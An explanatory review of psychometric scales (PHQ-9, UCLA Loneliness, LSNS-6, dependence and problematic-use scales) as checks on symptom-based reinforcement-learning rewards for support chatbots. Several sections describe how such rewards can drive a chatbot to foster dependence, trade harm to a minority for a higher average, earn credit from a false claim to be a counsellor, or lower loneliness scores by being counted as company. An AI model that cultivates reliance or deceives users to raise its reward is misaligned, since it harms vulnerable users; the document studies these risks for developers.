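# Loneliness, Dependence and Adverse-Effect Scales as Checks on Symptom-Based Rewards for Support Chatbots

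## What a symptom score rewards and what it leaves out

A support chatbot is a conversational program, today usually a large language model, that people turn to when they feel anxious, low or alone. To tell whether it helps, developers can use a symptom scale, a validated questionnaire from clinical research that scores how severe a complaint is. They can use the scale to judge a finished chatbot, or to train one with a symptom reward, a training signal that increases with each point a user's score drops.

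A falling symptom score can accompany bad outcomes. A user may feel better but come to rely on the chatbot or see less of other people, and some users may get worse while the average improves. Psychologists also have questionnaires that measure loneliness, dependence or problematic use, and unwanted effects. These serve as harm scales when used to check a symptom scale. What they would need to add depends on what the symptom scale already measures.

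### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

The PHQ-9, the depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire, asks patients to report how often nine problems have bothered them over the last two weeks: little interest or pleasure in things, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, moving noticeably slowly or restlessly, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", giving a total between 0 and 27. The official manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, sets the threshold for mild depression at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. In its worked example, a patient with three answers of 1, two of 2 and three of 3 scores 16. The GAD-7 measures anxiety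 over the same two-week period, with seven items and a total between 0 and 21. One item on Northern Health's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Patient Health Questionnaire (GAD-7/PHQ-9)* (2019) is "trouble relaxing".

The PHQ-9 form has a further question about how hard the listed problems have made it to work, run a home or get along with other people, but the answer doesn't count toward the total. This is the closest the form comes to covering a person's social life. It has no item on loneliness or on where any relief came from.

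Reliability is the degree to which a scale gives the same result when nothing about the person has changed. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. The PHQ-9 does well on both. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) reports results from 6,000 patients in general and obstetric clinics. When a mental health professional asked some of them the same questions by telephone within 48 hours, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84. Among 580 patients who also had a structured interview, 88% of those with major depression scored 10 or higher, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. But these patients filled in the form before seeing a doctor, and no system was being trained to lower their scores, so the results do not establish how the scale would behave as a training target.

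### How a score changes a chatbot

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. It adjusts the chatbot's policy, its learned way of choosing replies, which assigns a probability to each possible next word given the conversation so far. When the score arrives only at the end of a conversation, training runs roughly as follows.

1. The chatbot talks with a person or with a simulated user, a language model that plays a help-seeker. It draws its words at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the same opening can lead to quite different conversations.
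2. At the end, a person or a model supplies a number, for instance how distressed the user still is.
3. The training algorithm compares this number with the one it expected. The difference is the advantage.
4. After a better result than expected, the algorithm alters the model so that the replies in that conversation become more probable. After a worse one it makes them less probable.
5. Over many conversations the policy shifts towards whatever tends to come before a good number.

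A common algorithm for the fourth step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) explains that PPO's main safeguard is to divide a reply's new probability by its old one and clip the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that a single lucky conversation cannot change the policy drastically.

Why the number went up makes no difference in this loop. A single final score also can't show which reply helped. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to ease this problem in *EIBench* by scoring the user's state after every turn. The algorithm maximises the average reward across conversations, so the worst conversation counts no more than any other.

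### Distress scores in use

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, built a counselling agent starting from 1,053 recorded conversations between people seeking support and people giving it. The seekers had rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after each conversation, and the reward is the drop between the two ratings.

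The supporters in the recorded conversations often missed chances to help, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation, find three replies that could have been better and write replacements. This is the "hindsight" in the title. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 then wrote an imagined continuation from one of the new replies. No real seeker could rate the invented ending, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 as a reward model. It read ten real conversations with their ratings, then the invented one with its starting rating, and predicted the final intensity from 1 to 5.

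In the paper's example, a student under pressure from parents starts at a score of 4 and the model predicts a drop to 2, which gives a reward of two points. During the conversation, the student asks whether the supporter knows any free counsellors, and the supporter claims to be one. That claim would be false if a chatbot made it, but the conversation still enters the training data as a success.

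Hong and colleagues then trained a small model on the stored conversations alone. For each word *a* that the supporter wrote after a conversation so far *s*, the algorithm estimates Q, the final reward to expect after that word, and V, the reward to expect from the best word available at that point. Only the last word carries an actual reward *r*. Every earlier word takes its value from the position *s′* that it leads to:

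Q(*s*, *a*) ≈ *r* + γV(*s′*)

The researchers set the discount γ at 0.99, so the final reward shrinks by 1% with each of the supporter's words, counting back from the end of the conversation. About 37% of it remains 100 words before the end and about 5% at 300 words, so the opening lines of a long conversation get only a faint signal from the final rating. The trained agent shifts its probabilities towards words with a high Q relative to V.

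Fifteen people tried each version of the agent three times, for at most 15 turns, on a problem they had picked from the dataset. Their negative emotion fell by an average of 1.7 points with the fully trained agent, compared with 1.2 with a prompted GPT-3.5 and 1.1 with a model that imitated the most successful human supporters. This is weak evidence of relief at the end of a chat, and no evidence of how people felt the next morning, because the sample was small, the 1.7 had a standard deviation of 0.9, and the scores cover only the chat itself.

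Several systems from 2025 and 2026 replace the recorded seeker with a simulated user. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The score is used for both training and evaluation. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark built from the same kind of simulated user. EIBench is also used for both, with one score for negative emotion and another for the user's relation to the chatbot. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) uses a simulated seeker for training. After each simulated turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the seeker feels worse, the same or better, or has solved the problem, and the chatbot learns from the reply with the better series of verdicts.

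None of these numbers is a PHQ-9 score. A likely reason is that the form covers two weeks and a chat lasts minutes. Where the PHQ family does turn up near a chatbot, it mostly has another job:

- Seo and Lee (2024), in *DiagESC*, worked its questions into support conversations to screen for depression, so the score neither trains the chatbot nor evaluates it.
- *Learning When to Ask* (2025) concerns a robot interviewer whose reward includes the PHQ-8, the same form without the self-harm item. The score helps to train the robot, but the payment is for growing certainty about the diagnosis, and a patient who feels better earns it nothing.
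- Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2025), in *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, used real PHQ-9 records of medical interns to decide which problem an invented piece of advice should address. Their model learned from labels that marked the advice as effective or ineffective, so the PHQ-9 shaped the training data without being the reward.
- *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) draws on 3,953 users of Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot, who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. The aim is to estimate severity from chat text. That is measurement, and the score does not train Ash.

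Other developers score the chatbot's reply instead of the user's state. *TherapyGym* (2026) rewards therapist skill and safety. Zhang and Ive's reward combines fluency, fitting emotion, relevance, empathy and tone, and *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a wider move towards written rubrics. Such scores do not reward mood directly, but they also do not measure whether anyone felt better, so an outcome score remains attractive despite its gaps.

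### Relief that depends on coming back

Two users might both start at 16 on the PHQ-9 and score 8 a month later. One talks to the chatbot every night and would return to 15 within weeks of losing access to it. The other learned a few useful habits early on, stopped using the app and stays at 8. A reward based on the drop in symptom score gives the chatbot the same eight points for each user, because the differences between them appear after the second questionnaire or in parts of their lives that the nine items do not cover.

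Rewarding each conversation separately makes this worse. On the scale that Hong and colleagues used, a user who goes from 4 to 2 on each of five evenings yields ten points in a week, while one who recovers for good on Monday yields two. The systems above do not add up rewards over days, so their training gives no direct incentive to bring people back or to let them stop coming.

Some of the newer rewards tend to encourage attachment. Wang and colleagues instruct their chatbot to improve a friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer". Zhu and colleagues rightly distinguish relief from the relationship, but half of their turn-by-turn reward is for the relationship, meaning the user's trust in the chatbot and willingness to engage with it. They also include scenes where the chatbot must hold a boundary under pressure, which should help somewhat. A person has to trust a source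 of support to benefit from it, so some of this reward is surely harmless. But a rising relationship score looks the same whether the user trusts the chatbot or has begun to need it.

Patients with milder depression tend to have better social functioning, which is an argument for rewarding symptom reduction alone. In Kroenke and colleagues' general clinics, average social functioning fell from 92 out of 100 among patients with minimal symptoms to 40 among those with severe symptoms, and it correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.52 across all patients. This suggests that people whose depression lifts will often see more of others. But the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in social functioning, and it compares different patients at one moment. A chatbot that lowers the score by standing in for company could do so without the user seeing more of other people.

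### The minority inside an average

Now take 100 users who all begin at 14, in the moderate range. After a month 90 have improved by 5 points and 10 have worsened by 6. The mean improvement is

(90 × 5 − 10 × 6) / 100 = 3.9 points.

No user changed by 3.9 points. Ninety people are now at 9, which is mild, and ten are at 20, which is severe and for which the manual proposes starting medication at once. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a paper on a Swedish trial, gives five points as a suggested clinically relevant change, and both groups changed by at least that much. Researchers use the reliable change index to judge separately whether one person's six-point change exceeds the noise of the questionnaire.

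In a published trial this would be a reporting fault, and a careful reader could ask for the distribution, but in a reward it changes what the chatbot learns to do. Suppose another policy would improve all 100 users by 3.8 points and make nobody worse. An algorithm that maximises the mean would still select the policy that harms ten people, because its mean is a tenth of a point higher. If those ten drop out before the second questionnaire, the average rises to 5.0 because only the 90 who remain are counted.

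Wang and colleagues' results show that an average score is only a loose guide to how many conversations end badly. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 62.7 with their simulated users, and 14% of its conversations ended with an emotion score below 10. One of their own trained models averaged 61.7, but 23% of its conversations ended below 10. Their best model averaged 79.2, and 9% of its conversations still ended below 10. These conversations were simulated, but an average can hide bad outcomes among patients in the same way.

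Improvement on some items can also offset worsening on others within one person's total. If sleep, appetite and energy each improve by a point while thoughts of death go from "not at all" to "several days", the PHQ-9 total falls by two and a symptom-based reward rises. According to the manual, a positive answer to the item on thoughts of death can only be assessed in a clinical interview. Anyone building a symptom-based reward should leave that item out of the sum and act on it separately.

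A dependence scale might distinguish people who use the chatbot every night from those who have stopped using it, and a loneliness scale might detect withdrawal from other people. A count of users who got worse would show harm that an average symptom score can hide. Each of these measures would also be imperfect, and developers would have to weigh it against the symptom score. It is unclear whether adding them to a symptom-based reward would close these gaps.

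## Measuring loneliness and social contact

Loneliness is the felt lack of company or closeness. Researchers can't tell whether people are lonely from whether they live alone or have a busy family life, so they ask them how they feel. Most use the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022), which reviews the eight most common questionnaires, found it in 64% of the studies in its database. Researchers need a different questionnaire to measure social isolation, which means having few social contacts.

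### Twenty, eight or three items

*Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) gives the original 20-item scale an alpha of 0.96. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different items agree, with 1 as the maximum. Scores taken two months apart correlated at 0.73. A 1980 revision has ten statements that describe loneliness, such as "I feel left out", and ten that describe its opposite. People answer each with never, rarely, sometimes or often. For a later revision, Version 3, *Hikikomori in the Middle East* cites alphas between 0.89 and 0.94.

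Hays and DiMatteo published an eight-item version, the ULS-8, in 1987. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*, which used the scale, reports an original alpha of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.91 with the 20-item version. Alpha was lower in some later samples, at 0.77 among older adults in *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness* and 0.79 in *Loneliness and socio-demographic predictors of life satisfaction among Saudi young adults*.

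Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) developed the three-item version because they needed a scale short enough for a telephone interview. In *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, they describe picking the items that best represented the main factor in the 20-item scale and rewording them as questions about how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated from others. Each question has three possible answers. Alpha was 0.72 in both of their samples.

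In a Chicago sample of 229 people, the three items correlated at 0.82 with the full scale. This somewhat overstates how well they match, because participants filled in only the 20-item form and the researchers took the three answers from it, so the same answers count on both sides of the correlation. Cronbach's alpha also varies between groups, so developers should calculate it for their own users. The three items had an alpha of 0.85 in *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*, which is higher than the ULS-8 had in some groups.

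Shortening also changes what the scale measures. Maes and colleagues sorted the 20 items by the kind of loneliness they capture. Emotional loneliness is the lack of a close attachment to someone who understands you and is there when needed. Social loneliness is the lack of a group to belong to and spend time with. They coded seven items as emotional, eleven as social and two as neither. Two of the ULS-8's eight items are the ones coded as neither, and only one is emotional. The three-item version has no emotional items. This makes the short versions less useful for checking a support chatbot, because a confidant is the relationship a chatbot seems most likely to replace. A user who stops confiding in a sister but still sees friends at weekends might give the same three answers as before.

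The three-item version also has a floor effect in the general population. The 2,182 older Americans in Hughes and colleagues' larger sample averaged 3.9 on a scale that starts at 3. This matters less for a harm scale than for a symptom scale, because detecting harm mainly requires room for scores to get worse.

### Counting contacts with the LSNS-6

The Lubben Social Network Scale dates from 1988, and its six-item form, the LSNS-6, from 2002. Boston College's *Description of the LSNS* presents it as a brief measure of isolation in older adults. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help, and they answer the same three questions about friends. Under the scoring in PhenX Toolkit's *Supplemental Information*, each answer scores 0 for none, 1 for one person, 2 for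 two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more, for a total between 0 and 30. A scoring sheet from the University of Miami treats a total below 12 as a high risk of isolation.

In *Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben Social Network Scale*, Lubben, Iliffe and colleagues (2006) tested the scale's cut-points on older people living at home. They classed 20% of respondents in Hamburg, 15% in London and 11% in Solothurn, Switzerland, as at risk. They did not test whether the same cut-points suit chatbot users in their twenties.

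Only two of the six questions are about contact and the other four are about closeness, so the total doesn't measure contact alone. It can also miss gradual withdrawal. A user who goes from seeing three friends every week to seeing each of them once a month keeps the same score, and so does one whose circle shrinks from eight friends to five. Boston College's *Lubben Social Network Scale* reproduces the longer revised form, which includes a question on how often the person is in touch with the relative they have most contact with. The answers range from "less than monthly" to "daily". A developer worried about withdrawal should borrow that question and ask it about friends as well.

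A loneliness score can't replace a count of social contacts. Hughes and colleagues compared loneliness with marital status, living arrangements, volunteering, helping relatives and neighbourhood safety. Each was related to loneliness in the expected direction, but none explained more than 5% of the variation in it. A user's loneliness can therefore fall even as their contacts fall. If that happens, the chatbot may have replaced other people, but a developer who measured only loneliness would count it as a success.

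*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) used both scales to survey 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Network size was one of several predictors of loneliness, along with neuroticism and problematic use.

### A chatbot counted as company

Scoring the ULS-8 according to the form hosted by UCLA means reversing items 3 and 6, so that "never" counts as 4 and "often" as 1, and then averaging all eight items. Suppose a user fills it in before starting to use a chatbot and again a month later. Their contact with other people has not changed, but they now regard the chatbot as company.

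| ULS-8 item | Kind of loneliness (Maes and colleagues) | First answer | Points | Second answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I lack companionship | Social | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. There is no one I can turn to | Emotional | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. I am an outgoing person (reversed) | Neither | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. I feel left out | Social | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. I feel isolated from others | Social | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
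| 6. I can find companionship when I want it (reversed) | Social | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 7. I am unhappy being so withdrawn | Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8. People are around me but not with me | Social | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **22** | | **19** |

The mean falls from 2.75 to 2.38. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average starting score of 2.22 (standard deviation 0.77) for the 981 adults in its four-week ChatGPT trial. The user in the example starts out clearly lonelier than that average and ends up close to it. If they also stopped feeling a lack of companionship and answered 1 to the first item, the total would be 17.

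Loneliness is a feeling, so the lower score can fairly be called correct if the user really does feel that they have someone to turn to. But that score doesn't help a developer who added the scale to detect when users withdraw from other people.

It is unclear how many users answer this way. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases a Reddit post in which a user of the companion chatbot Replika calls it an "assistant, companion, and close friend". Some users evidently use the questionnaire's words for software, though a Reddit post can't show how they would fill in a form.

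A change in how users interpret the items could matter for a group's mean even if it is too small to detect in one person. With an alpha of 0.84 and the standard deviation in Fang and colleagues' sample, the standard error is about 0.3 points for one score and about 0.4 for the difference between two scores. A drop of 0.38 in a single user could therefore be measurement error. Averaging over many users reduces that error but doesn't remove a shared change in interpretation. If a fifth of users reinterpreted the two items as in the example, the group's mean would fall by 0.075, which is larger than the differences in loneliness of 0.03 to 0.04 that Fang and colleagues found between text and voice chatbots.

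The LSNS-6 has the same weakness, because a chatbot fits its description of a friend whom someone hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and can call on for help. A user with one human friend who counts the chatbot as a second gains three points, enough to raise a total of 10 above the threshold of 12. This miscounting was probably not widespread in Fang and colleagues' trial, because people who saw the chatbot as a friend reported slightly less contact with others, whereas miscounting would have increased the contact they reported.

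### Whether to write "people" into the items

Researchers can change the wording, for instance to "There is no person I can turn to", or instruct users to leave chatbots out of their answers. Scores on an altered form can't be compared with published averages, though, because those averages are based on the original wording.

Keeping the original wording may not guarantee comparable scores either. Comparing the averages of two groups requires scalar invariance, which means that equally lonely people give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Maes and colleagues found that studies had mostly tested this between men and women. If chatbot users count software as "companionship" and other people do not, the two groups are answering different questions.

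Researchers have also been altering the ULS-8 for years:

- The Turkish version in *The Mediating Role of Hopelessness in the Relationship Between Social Media Addiction* has seven items.
- *The impact of interaction with children on internet addiction in older adults* gives five possible answers instead of four.
- The eight-item version in *The impact of loneliness and social adaptation on depressive symptoms* leaves out "I can find companionship when I want it", the item that moved most in the example.
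- The study of sleep and anxiety in older adults labels its answers never, sometimes, often and always. "Sometimes" scores 2 there and 3 on the UCLA form.

Anyone comparing users with a published average should first check that the items and answer labels match the published version. An experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two chatbots compares the groups with each other, so published averages hardly matter and changing the wording does little harm.

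Where norms do matter, it is better to leave the ULS-8 unchanged and add extra items after it. The 20-item scale already has four suitable ones, "There are people I feel close to", "There are people who really understand me", "There are people I can talk to" and "There are people I can turn to". The last is nearly the opposite of item 2, "There is no one I can turn to". A user who answers "never" to item 2 but "rarely" to "There are people I can turn to" may well be counting the chatbot as someone to turn to. People do answer inconsistently, so a single mismatch means little, but a gap that widens across many users over several months would deserve attention. Ohio State University's *Older Adult Measure* has even more specific questions, about how many family members, friends and neighbours the person sees face to face.

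### How fast loneliness scores move

Loneliness scores tend to be stable. The original scale's retest correlation was 0.73 over two months, and Hughes and colleagues cite the same figure over one year. In the ChatGPT trial, a participant who started one point lonelier than another finished about 0.88 points lonelier, other things being equal.

A retest correlation only shows whether people keep their places relative to each other, so it would be perfect even if everyone became half a point less lonely. Circumstances can also quickly change how lonely someone is. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who follows a spouse through a series of job transfers and is lonely in one town but not in another. So a month is long enough for a large change, but most users probably won't show one.

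The ULS-8's wording may also make its score slower to reflect change. Unlike the PHQ-9, the form gives no time period, so one user may answer about the past few days and another about the past few years. Adding "in the last two weeks" would probably make the scale more responsive and would match the PHQ-9, but it would again somewhat reduce comparability.

A rating of how lonely someone feels just after a chat measures something different from a loneliness scale. *The Missing Measure of Loneliness* distinguishes transient loneliness, which alerts people to gaps in their social life much as hunger alerts them to a need for food, from chronic loneliness, which persists and harms health. A low rating after a chat shows that the feeling has eased for now, but the gap may remain, and in some users the relief might even remove the reason to ring a friend. Fang and colleagues measured the two separately,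 asking for ratings of emotional state before and after each day's chat and giving the loneliness scale in a weekly survey. A developer should do the same and avoid giving the ULS-8 right after a conversation, when users are most likely to think of the chatbot as someone to turn to.

### How much loneliness adds to a depression score

Hughes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between their three loneliness items and depressive symptoms in the national sample, and 0.49 in Chicago. They measured symptoms with the CES-D rather than the PHQ-9, so these figures are only a guide to the correlation with PHQ-9 scores.

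A correlation of 0.48 means that the two scores share a little under a quarter of their variation (0.48² = 0.23). Part of that overlap arises because the CES-D, unlike the PHQ-9, has an item on feeling lonely. However, a scale with an alpha of 0.72 contains a good deal of random error, which weakens any correlation. Correcting for that error raises the correlation to about 0.57 and the shared variation to about a third.

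Even so, most of the variation in loneliness is separate from depression. Using a person's CES-D score to predict their loneliness score would reduce the typical error by only 12%. The PHQ-9 should do no better, and probably a little worse. Loneliness was also only weakly correlated with some of the symptoms that make up a depression score, such as "couldn't get going" (0.20 in the national sample). A chatbot could improve a user's PHQ-9 score by improving their sleep and energy, without much effect on their loneliness.

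These figures, like the PHQ-9's correlation with social functioning, compare different people at a single point in time. Only trials that measure both scores repeatedly can show whether they diverge within the same person.

### Which version suits a support chatbot

The three-item version is the easiest to repeat inside an app, and its brevity should help keep people answering. It is also harder for a chatbot to improve scores on this version than one might expect, because being left out and being isolated from others both refer to other people. Neither of the answers that changed in the example belongs to this version. It is precise enough to track the average of thousands of users but not to judge one person, and it has no items on emotional loneliness.

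The 20-item version is the best choice for a small trial or for tracking individuals. It is the most reliable version, it covers both kinds of loneliness, and several of its items refer to people. However, few users of a commercial app are likely to fill it in every month.

The ULS-8 allows direct comparison with the studies by Fang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. It is a doubtful check on its own, because a chatbot can plausibly satisfy three of its eight items and two others don't measure loneliness. Adding the four "There are people" items makes it much more useful, and twelve items is still short. This version seems the best default, given on the same schedule as the PHQ-9. The LSNS-6 should go with it, with the extra question on frequency of contact and an instruction to count only humans. A company would have to ask about permission first, since UCLA waives it only for non-profit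 research.

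## Measuring emotional dependence and problematic use

Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and being distressed when it is unavailable. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that impairs other parts of life. Either can occur without the other. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every night and would be distraught without it may still work, sleep and see friends as usual, while someone else may lose whole weekends to a chatbot without feeling any bond with it. Fang and colleagues therefore measured the two separately in their ChatGPT trial, using one questionnaire from research on relationships and another from research on addictive behaviour.

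### The ADS-9, a scale about other people

Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) developed the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) to detect when one person depends too heavily on another. The scale is based on the view that some dependence is normal and becomes pathological only when it causes excessive suffering. The validation sample of 762 people included 212 emotionally dependent patients, 272 people who had an addiction but were not emotionally dependent, and 278 people from the general population. Including the addicted group made this a fairly demanding test, because a scale that measured only compulsive tendencies would not easily distinguish them from the dependent patients.

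Factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, produced two subscales. Five items measure Craving, an urgent need for the other person accompanied by disturbing feelings. Four measure Submission, adapting and giving way to the other person. The scale had scalar invariance across the three groups, so their average scores can be compared.

Fang and colleagues used only the Craving items and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. Nobody in the validation sample had answered questions about software, and the rewording also affects whether people can answer from experience. Most people in a relationship could do so for an item such as "I feel desperate when I can't reach my partner" (an invented example), because partners travel, ignore messages and sometimes leave. A chatbot normally answers within seconds at any hour, so its users have to imagine its absence. They may misjudge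 how they would feel, and their scores could stay low until the service fails or the company retires the model.

Leaving out the Submission items seems reasonable for a chatbot that makes no demands on its users, but some chatbots do make demands. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companion chatbots programmed to appear needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them every day. Fang and colleagues also note that people who depend on Replika often believe it has needs they must attend to. The Craving items would probably miss much of this sense of obligation. A developer whose chatbot has a name and a personality should adapt the Submission items too.

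### Checking a reworded scale

*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* documents one such adaptation in more detail than most. The researchers replaced romantic partners with AI in a set of craving items, then reworded those that still sounded romantic. Five experts judged whether the items were relevant and clear. Agreement on single items ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 and averaged 0.96. This is good evidence that the wording is sensible, but it can't establish how users will answer.

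That takes data from users. The craving items should still form a separate group when people answer about a chatbot, and scores should be comparable between different kinds of users, such as those of companion apps and general assistants. Developers should also compare people who have sought help to stop using a chatbot with equally heavy users who have not. If the two groups score the same, the scale is probably measuring heavy use. The most direct test is an outage or a planned week without the chatbot. People with high scores should find it harder than people with low ones, since the scale is supposed to measure distress at the chatbot's absence.

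A high correlation with another dependence scale is weaker evidence, because the scales can contain similar questions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, combined several questionnaires, including an affective dependence scale and two scales of AI dependence or problematic use, and removed overlapping items. Keeping those items would have counted the same complaint more than once.

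### Scales modelled on addiction

Yu, Chen and Yang's Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS, 2024) treats problematic use as a possible behavioural addiction, meaning an activity that a person loses control over, as can happen with drug use. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the scale covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and mood modification (using the chatbot to change how one feels).

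*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, reports that Yu and colleagues tested the PCUS on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found high internal consistency and retest reliability. A Turkish version, tested on 391 adults, kept all 11 items. Scores were higher among people who used ChatGPT for longer and among those who were more depressed. The link with depression makes PCUS scores harder to interpret alongside the PHQ-9, because both scores could fall when a person's mood improves, even if their habits haven't changed.

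Published accounts of the PCUS are also inconsistent about its answer format. The review describes four possible answers per item but gives a total score range of 11 to 55, although 11 items scored 1 to 4 can total at most 44. Fang and colleagues give the average score a range of 1 to 5 in most places and 1 to 4 in one.

Liu and colleagues adapted the Generalized Problematic Internet Use Scale (GPIUS2) for their survey of companion chatbot users. The alpha of 0.91 that they cite comes from the original internet version. They also shortened some of their scales to the items that had best represented each factor in earlier studies, but items that work well for internet use may not be the best ones for chatbots. A heavy internet user can have a busy social life online, while time with a companion chatbot is usually time without other people, so the same answer may reflect different amounts of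 social contact.

### Newer scales for AI use

Researchers have produced many new scales since the PCUS, most with little testing. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that eight studies of problematic AI use did not explicitly define it. Ten studies in the review used questionnaires their researchers had written, and only three of those ten checked them with factor analysis. Five set out to validate a new scale. Three of the newer scales seem the most useful to know about.

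The six-item Problematic Generative AI Use Scale is the easiest to fit into an app. In *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, it had an alpha of 0.85 among 677 people, and a single factor fitted the answers well. One item is "I tried to cut down on the use of [generative AI] without success". *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* quotes another, about feeling an urge to use it more and more. Both studies broadened the original items from conversational AI to generative AI, so the developer of a support chatbot should use the original wording.

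*Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had by far the largest sample, 19,484 Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 9. The researchers split the sample at random, looked for the factors in one part and checked them in the other, which guards against a structure that fits only by chance. They also tested whether the scale works alike for boys and girls and in different types of school. But these are children who probably use AI a good deal for homework, so the scale needs separate testing in adults who use chatbots for comfort.

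The LLM dependence scale, which the scoping review describes, measures two kinds of dependence. The "functional" part covers trust in a language model's output. The "existential" part covers withdrawal, tolerance (needing more of the activity to get the same effect) and impaired functioning. Separating them is useful for general assistants, because a user who would struggle to write work emails without ChatGPT might otherwise look emotionally dependent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that several home-made scales may confuse the two. The label "functional" could mislead, though, because addiction researchers use "functional dependence" for dependence that impairs a person's functioning.

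### Whether it is attachment or addiction

Several lines of research find addiction-like patterns in chatbot use. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a University of British Columbia news release, reports that some people's chatbot habits have become addictive and affect their daily lives. It attributes this to chatbots' ability to grant almost any request immediately and with little effort. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* cites a preprint on this "AI Genie" idea that proposes three patterns: escapist roleplay, treating the chatbot as a companion, and endless questioning. Among 123 Replika users recruited from social media groups, those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

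In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They looked for the six signs in a standard model of behavioural addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's thinking), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Romantic partner chatbots were mainly associated with mood modification (38%). Disruption to daily life was more typical of chatbots acting as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). The coach result is relevant to support chatbots, many of which resemble a coach more than a romantic partner.

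These percentages don't estimate how many users are addicted, because people choose what to post and the researchers inferred the signs from the text without interviewing anyone. They also relabelled tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", although a person can be attached to something without needing more and more of it. It is better to define attachment separately from salience, tolerance and withdrawal, as Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *How AI Companionship Develops*.

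Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors object to this kind of blurring in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they hold studies to strict definitions. Psychological attachment has four functions: a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for safety when distressed, uses them as a base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. Addiction likewise requires lost control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite harm. The reviewers conclude that the 12 studies they examined demonstrate neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction, and that people's involvement with these systems varies widely.

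The review is a useful correction to loose language, but it is weak evidence that chatbot addiction doesn't exist. It covers only twelve studies, two of them preprints, and the set isn't exhaustive. The team had lost the logs of its original database search and had to reconstruct the selection. The review also includes robots and older scripted chatbots, and is limited to work from 2010 to 2025. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue instead for an addiction framework and suggest that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people, but their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations.

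The two sides disagree more about how to interpret users' reports than about the reports themselves. Some users clearly report losing control. To count as a distinct disorder, the signs would have to occur together, last for months and cause impairment that depression or loneliness doesn't already explain. Surveys at a single point in time can't settle whether they do. Developers don't have to wait for an answer, since a user who neglects work because of a chatbot has a problem whether or not it is a disorder. But they should avoid calling a high score a diagnosis.

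### When leaning on a chatbot is appropriate

People in psychotherapy often rely on their therapist for a time. They save up problems for the next session and may feel uneasy when the therapist goes on holiday. People wouldn't usually call this harmful if the patient is recovering and doing more on their own. A chatbot could play a similar role, so a scale that counts every sign of reliance as harm would penalise a chatbot for helping.

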